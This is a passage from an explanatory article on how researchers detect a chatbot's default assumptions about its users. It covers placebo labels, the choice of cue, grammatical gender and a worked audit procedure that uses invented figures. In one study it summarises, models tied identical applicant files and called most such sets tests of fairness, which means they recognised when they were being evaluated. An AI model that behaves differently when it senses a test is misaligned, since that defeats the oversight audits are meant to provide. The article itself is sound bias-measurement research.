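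This experiment compared two models, but it also matters for comparisons between labels. Suppose stating any gender moves a reply by a distance of 0.10, and stating the wrong one adds another 0.20 on prompts where gender matters. If those make up 5.7 per cent of the prompts, the average distance is only about 0.01 higher for the wrong label than for the right one. In Tan and Lee's study, chance could explain a spread at least that large between labels in GPT-4o mini's results. The label comparison could therefore miss a fairly strong assumption because gender matters in so few of the prompts.

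A model that almost never shows an assumption in ordinary use may not have one there. The retrained model may have learned to favour women only on questions like those in its training, and may leave gender open when it writes a travel guide. This reading is reasonable, so the claim "this model assumes a female user" is too broad and needs to specify the kind of request. The assumption would still matter for people who ask about clothes or health, even if it never appeared anywhere else.

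When a user asked what to wear to a black-tie wedding, the three unmodified models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested gave separate advice for men and for women, even in conversations where the user had stated a gender. In contrast, the same sort of question reveals a trained-in assumption in another model.

### Names in real conversations

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, used real ChatGPT conversations rather than invented prompts, which may not resemble what people send. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the researchers took the first message of a chat and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They tested six models across millions of chats, using names typical of men or women and of four racial groups. Another language model compared the replies, which limited how many private chats people had to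 read.

The groups' replies did not differ significantly in quality, such as accuracy or clarity. Across random English prompts, fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs of replies showed a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo but stayed below 1 per cent for the other models. The language model's judgements matched people's less well for race than for gender, so the results for race are less certain.

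The study compares one group of names with another, so it can't show whom ChatGPT assumes an unnamed user to be. It does limit how much that assumption could matter, because if ChatGPT treats Mary and John alike, assuming that an unnamed user is like one rather than the other should make little difference to its answers. This argument is limited because a first name is a weak cue. A model might ignore the name "Mary" and still give different advice to someone whose messages led it to assume they were a woman.

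One real prompt, a request for 5 projects for "ECE", is close to ideal for finding a default. "ECE" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, so the model has to favour one reading, and how often it used each depended on the user's name. Replies to an unnamed user could then be compared with replies to each group of names to see which they resemble. But replacing "5" with "some" made the mix of replies the same for both names, so a default inferred from one wording of one question could easily be an accident of that wording.

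Eloundou and colleagues also found that these biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred replies. Before that stage, a version of GPT-4o mini answered the prompt "What is 44:4" with a remark about infants when the user was named Melissa and one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms when the user was named Anthony. The finished model told both users that the answer was 11. Training can therefore make replies to different users more alike without revealing, or necessarily changing, what the model infers about them.

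### Grammatical gender

In some languages, a model's wording can show an assumption about the user without any comparison between prompts. In Spanish, "Are you ready?" is "¿Estás listo?" to a man and "¿Estás lista?" to a woman. A chatbot that uses either form has assigned the user a gender, although it can often avoid this by rephrasing or writing both endings.

Spanish speakers often use the masculine when they don't know someone's gender, so "listo" may mean that the model assumes the user is a man or that it is following this convention. The same ambiguity arises with "poet" and "poetess". The feminine has no such general use, so "lista" would be much stronger evidence of an assumption. Counting only masculine endings would exaggerate a male default.

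Comparing the endings across topics would be more informative than counting them overall. If a chatbot used the masculine for everyone, including users who asked about their own pregnancy, the form would evidently be a habit of grammar. If it wrote the feminine "lista" to people asking about nursing courses and the masculine "listo" to people asking about engineering courses, it would be inferring gender from the subject. The test would have to exclude prompts in which users' own grammar reveals their gender, such as "estoy cansada" ("I'm tired", in the feminine).

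## Controls, cue choice and the design of a sound comparison

Researchers use placebo labels to measure the mention effect. Without that measurement, they can't interpret how a reply changes when they add "I'm Muslim" to a request.

In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) compare the usual design to a drug trial without a placebo group. They tested four older models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4). Each prompt gave one detail about a person and asked how that person would answer a multiple-choice question. Four kinds of detail were cultural (country, name, food and words for relatives), and the other five were placebos (an illness, a hobby, a programming language, a planet and a house number). Using 30 examples of each kind, five wordings and 200 questions, they gave each model 270,000 prompts.

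Half the questions were about etiquette and other matters that depend on culture. The rest were science questions and everyday moral judgements, where no label should have changed the answer. For Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5, the answers varied about as much across the placebo labels as across the cultural ones, whatever the question. Only GPT-4 behaved roughly as expected. Its answers to the moral questions varied, but Mukherjee and colleagues note in the published version that some of the supposedly neutral questions are culturally sensitive.

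One question was whether it is acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses. When the person was learning the programming language Java, Llama answered that it was not, but when the person was learning Groovy, another programming language, Llama judged the sentence's grammar instead and answered "acceptable".

Llama's science answers also show that a search for the nearest label can give different results depending on the cue used for a country. "India" changed 7 of 50 answers, the fewest of any country name, but "biryani", the food that stood for India, changed 14, close to the highest count for any label. The food result weakens the usual inference from the country names, that Llama assumes an Indian is taking the exam.

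### What a placebo arm separates

Let *m*₀ be the average result with no label, *m*(*g*) the average with identity label *g*, and *m*(placebo) the average over several placebo labels. Then

*m*(*g*) − *m*₀ = [*m*(*g*) − *m*(placebo)] + [*m*(placebo) − *m*₀].

The last bracket is the mention effect, and the one before it is the part of the change that depends on which identity the user stated. The spread among the placebo labels is also useful, because an identity label whose effect falls within it has changed the output no more than an arbitrary fact would. This was a problem with Schäfer and colleagues' profiles, where a star sign changed the ratings about as much as a race did.

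A placebo arm also changes the test for a default assumption. If a model already assumes its user is Christian, "I'm Christian" adds only the fact that the user has mentioned something personal. The reply should therefore match the replies to placebo labels, which may differ from the unlabelled baseline. A match doesn't prove that the model makes this assumption, because the replies would also match if the model ignored the label.

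An illness is a poor placebo for a medical question, and a favourite programming language is a poor one because it suggests an occupation. Using several unrelated placebos limits the error if one of them turns out to affect the model's answers.

### Names, dialect, past conversations and stated identities

Researchers can signal that a user is Black in several ways, and most studies use only one. Two studies from January 2026 tested whether the choice of cue affects the conclusion. Both used cues that described the user.

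Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They signalled race by stating it, by giving a first name, by placing an earlier conversation with a Black or White American before the question, or by rewriting the question in African American English. The table shows how closely the shifts from the baseline agreed when different cues signalled the same race.

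| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and stated identities | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The three lists of names hardly overlapped, so the near-perfect agreement between them suggests that the choice of names doesn't affect the result much. It does not mean that names give the same result as other cues.

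The direction of bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. A study with only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4 per cent of the time for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. Most of the differences were small enough to change sign easily, with average outcomes for the two races within 8 per cent of each other.

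One reason for the disagreement is that some cues barely signal race to the model. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99 per cent of users who had stated that they were Black. The figure was between 9 and 36 per cent for users with typically Black names, depending on the list of names used, and below 1 per cent for users whose only cue was an earlier conversation. If a Black-sounding name leaves a reply close to the baseline, the model may not have connected the name with a race.

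Cues also change the prompt in ways unrelated to identity. The average prompt had 42 words without a cue and 182 or 288 with an earlier conversation, depending on the collection. Dialect changes the wording of the request. OLMo never guessed "Black" from African American English, yet dialect produced the largest differences between races in any of the three models. Those differences may have been a response to the wording alone.

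### A cue for a White user compared with no cue

The regressions published by Tonneau and colleagues can also help check for default assumptions. Llama and OLMo guessed "White" for nearly every prompt without a cue. If that guess reflected how they were already treating the user, adding a cue for a White user should have changed their answers very little. The table gives the estimated differences from prompts with a White cue, holding constant the model's guess and the prompt's reading level.

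| Model and question | Black cue instead of White | No cue instead of White |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, "yes" to seeing a doctor | +0.4 points | +2.1 points |
| Llama, "yes" on a legal question | −1.5 points | +3.5 points |
| Llama, recommended salary | +$164 | −$697 |
| OLMo, "yes" to seeing a doctor | 0.0 points | −2.6 points |
| OLMo, "yes" on a legal question | +0.2 points | +6.5 points |
| OLMo, recommended salary | +$150 | −$578 |
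| GPT-5.2, "yes" to seeing a doctor | +1.3 points | −1.0 points |
| GPT-5.2, "yes" on a legal question | −1.0 points | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5.2, recommended salary | +$238 | +$289 |

In all six rows for Llama and OLMo, removing the cue made more difference than changing the race. This looks like a mention effect, although the added conversations and the bracketed "memory" notes may also have had an effect. Either way, the two models' guess that an unlabelled user is White did not predict their answers well. GPT-5.2 mostly guessed "Unknown" for prompts without a cue, and the values in its two columns are similar.

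### Similar answers, different conclusions

The other January study, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), collected 10.5 million replies from seven models, including Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. It used names, stated identities and earlier conversations to signal the user's age, gender or race. The 1,666 questions ranged from medical and legal advice to disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

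Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between results under different cues, much higher than those Tonneau and colleagues found, probably because the two studies correlated different things. Weeber and colleagues used the answers themselves, which differ between questions whatever the cue, as when a software engineer gets a higher salary recommendation than a museum educator. Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the baseline first, which removes those differences and leaves only the effect of the cue.

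Despite the high correlations, the cues led to different conclusions about groups. Weeber and colleagues tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and characteristic. They found significant differences in 20 when the user's message stated the identity, but in only one when the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, gave a name. When the cue was an earlier conversation written by a real person, they found differences in nine. In seven of those nine, no other cue showed exactly the same differences.

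A model may treat a stated identity as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer. If so, labelled prompts exaggerate how much identity affects answers in ordinary use. They also imitate default assumptions poorly, since a model makes those without any such cue.

On the Reddit disputes, every cue lowered the models' agreement with the forum's verdicts, by up to seven percentage points. This looks like another mention effect, but the study had no placebo labels to confirm it.

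### The wording of a label

Slightly rewording an identity prompt can affect the results more than changing the identity. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) found that wording had a strong influence across seven datasets and seven models. Lutz and colleagues found a more striking case when they had models describe themselves in character.

Their prompts were all in English, but when the prompt named the identity in the form "Think of a Hispanic woman", one of the five models wrote 98.8 per cent of its descriptions of Hispanic characters in another language. The figure fell to 2.3 per cent with "a person of race 'Hispanic'" and a similar phrase for gender, and to zero when a surname such as Garcia signalled the identity. A measure of distance between texts would probably put the first set of descriptions very far from an English baseline and the last much closer, although all three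 sets were meant to describe the same group.

Names can also fail to signal the intended identity. One model portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", whose surname was meant to signal a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. Researchers can catch such mismatches by reading some of the replies before they treat a label as a measure of the intended identity.

### When the format matters as much as the applicant

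*The Audit Decides the Verdict* examined audit format in September 2026 with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, so the names that signalled race and gender belonged to the people being judged, not to the user. The study compares named people with each other, without a nameless version, but its controls would also suit an unlabelled design.

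The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked sets of four. In some sets, all four files were identical except for names associated with different races. In others, the names came from a single group and only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. Disguised sets mixed files of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality and in each position. A placebo version of the disguised sets used names from only one group, so any difference between made-up groups would be a false alarm.

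The models tied all four people in every set of identical files, whether the names or the hobbies differed. A researcher who tested only race would have seen perfect equality and might have credited it to training against discrimination. The hobby sets show that the models may simply have recognised identical files. When asked to say in their own words what the request was for, the models described 89 per cent of both kinds of set as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2 per cent of disguised sets.

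None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In the disguised rankings, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so the study shows only that position mattered about as much as any demographic effect.

A result of "no effect" is informative only if the test could have detected one. The researchers added artificial differences of known size to the rankings of emergency patients and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis estimated an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For added differences of 0.10 and 0.05, the intervals included zero.

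They also found a mistake in one of their own checks. With one rewording of the instructions, Black applicants averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and White applicants 3.43, but the Black names in that part of the study had been paired with weaker applications. When every group had the same applications, Black applicants averaged 3.23 and White applicants 3.17. A comparison with an unlabelled baseline would have the same flaw if the labelled and unlabelled prompts used different questions.

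### No prompt is free of cues

A prompt without an identity label can still imply things about its writer. The medical, salary and legal questions that Tonneau and colleagues used mention Seattle, a B.S. degree and Hanover, New Hampshire. A model could reasonably infer from such details that the user is American, so a small effect from adding "I'm American" would be weak evidence about defaults in general. The spelling "colour" makes an American user less likely, and "A&E" for a hospital's emergency department suggests a British one. The topic is also a cue, as with questions about nursing or engineering courses.

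Language is perhaps the hardest cue to avoid, because a baseline must be written in some language and none is neutral. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates of social norms with survey answers. Switching from English to local languages changed the estimates for 16 societies and reduced the average error slightly. When the researchers combined four societies with four languages, the extra variation matched real differences better in two models but not in the other two.

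Some cues come from outside the message. A chatbot's system prompt may state the date or the country it serves, and a chatbot with memory may add facts from earlier chats. Someone who tests their own account with memory switched on has no unlabelled baseline, however carefully they word the question. Most researchers avoid this by sending prompts directly to the model through an API, but Tonneau and colleagues point out that those results may differ from what chatbot users see.

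Adding that the person is "of any gender, any race" to make the baseline more neutral generally introduces a label too, because the phrase brings up gender and race. A model may respond with a more careful answer or with advice for several groups. The addition made little difference when Schäfer and colleagues tried it with a character, but Christian and Mazor's instructions to ignore race and gender moved answers further from the unlabelled ones. That result is a reason not to expect a disclaimer to restore the answer a model would give if the prompt had not mentioned race or gender.

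*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction for simulated users, between leaving a preference out and having no particular preference. It also shows that a label can affect more than it states. When the prompt left colour preferences open, changing only a simulated user's attitude to risk could change the colour of phone case the model chose. Similarly, "I'm an immigrant" may change what a model assumes about a user's income or first language, so the difference from the unlabelled baseline may not be due to immigration alone.

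A prompt that doesn't mention identity is the better baseline because most users don't mention theirs. A prompt that says "any gender, any race" is worth running as an extra condition. If it changes the replies, either the model had been assuming a gender or race, or the phrase itself has an effect. Placebo labels can help distinguish between these explanations.

### A procedure with invented numbers

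Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot assumes that the people asking it for advice are men. The numbers below are invented.

1. Choose requests where the right answer depends on the identity. The researcher writes 60, with 15 each about clothes, health, careers and travel. A second model, the judge, sorts each reply by whether the advice suits only a man, only a woman, or either. The "lean" is the percentage of replies for a man minus the percentage for a woman.

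2. Write the baseline in several ways, with the same system prompt throughout and memory off. Four wordings give leans of 24, 26, 29 and 33 points, an average of 28. With only one wording, the researcher would not have known about this range.

3. Run every prompt repeatedly to set the noise floor. With ten runs of each, the first five give a lean of 27 and the last five 29. Random variation is therefore small beside the lean itself.

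4. Add several placebo labels, such as a house number or a favourite colour. Here they reduce the lean to 21 points. One possible reason is length: Sadi and colleagues found answers about 45 per cent longer when users claimed to be patients or physicians, and a longer answer has more room for advice to both men and women.

5. Test majority labels as well as minority ones, on exactly the same requests. The results, in percentages of replies, are:

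| Prompt | For a man | For a woman | For either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 38 | 10 | 52 |
| Placebo labels, average | 30 | 9 | 61 |
| "I'm a man" | 93 | 1 | 6 |
| "I'm a woman" | 1 | 94 | 5 |
| "I'm non-binary" | 6 | 5 | 89 |

6. Repeat the test with another kind of cue. Users with typically male names get advice only for men in 55 per cent of replies, and users with typically female names get advice only for women in 41 per cent. Names move the replies in the same direction as stated labels but less far. If the directions had differed, the researcher would have to report each cue separately and could not draw a general conclusion about gender.

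7. Validate the judge on replies from this experiment, without showing it the prompts. Weeber and colleagues relied on another study's validation of an earlier version of their judge, which is weaker evidence. In the example, two people classify 200 replies by hand. They find that the judge wrongly marks 5 per cent of the replies that suit either gender as "for a man", and 1 per cent as "for a woman". Since about half the unlabelled replies suit either, this adds roughly 2 points to the lean, far too little to explain it.

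8. Plant an effect of known size. The researcher replaces a random fifth of the unlabelled replies with replies to "I'm a man". These have a lean of 92, so the overall lean should rise by 0.2 × (92 − 28), or about 13 points. The analysis finds 12. When the researcher replaces only one reply in twenty, the expected rise is 3 points, and the analysis can't tell it from zero. A real effect that small would therefore go unnoticed.

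9. Report sizes with intervals, and correct for the number of tests. The intervals should treat the request as the unit, because 40 replies to one question about weddings are not 40 independent pieces of evidence. Across all 60 requests, the lean is 28 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 18 to 38.

The researcher also tests each topic. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no lean. Four tests give four chances of a false alarm, so the researcher uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, as *The Audit Decides the Verdict* does. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and sets the limit for the *k*th smallest at 0.05 × *k*/4. The largest *p*-value within its limit counts as significant, along with every smaller one.

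| Topic | Lean towards men | 95% interval | *p*-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 62 | 30 to 94 | 0.001 | 0.0125 |
| Health | 34 | 10 to 58 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Careers | 12 | 0.2 to 24 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |
| Travel | 4 | −4 to 12 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The results for clothes and health pass. Careers would have passed on its own, but it fails after correction.

Choosing the label nearest the baseline would have given the researcher the wrong answer. One way to measure the distance between two rows of percentages is to add up the differences between them and halve the total. By this measure, the baseline is 37 points from "I'm non-binary", 55 from "I'm a man" and 84 from "I'm a woman". "Non-binary" is nearest only because most replies to non-binary users, like most replies to users who haven't stated a gender, suit either gender.

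The mixture formula rules out the explanation that every unlabelled reply is written for either a man or a woman. If that were true, at most 6 per cent of the replies would suit both, because that is the highest figure under either label. The actual figure is 52 per cent, so about half of the replies make no assumption about gender.

This chatbot usually leaves gender open, but when it assumes one, it assumes a man about four times out of five (38 of the 48 per cent). The lean is clear for clothes and health, uncertain for careers and too small to detect for travel. The lean remains when users mention an irrelevant fact about themselves, so it is not limited to users who say nothing personal. A developer who wants to correct this could start with the questions about clothes, where the chatbot could ask who the outfit is for or describe options for both men and women.
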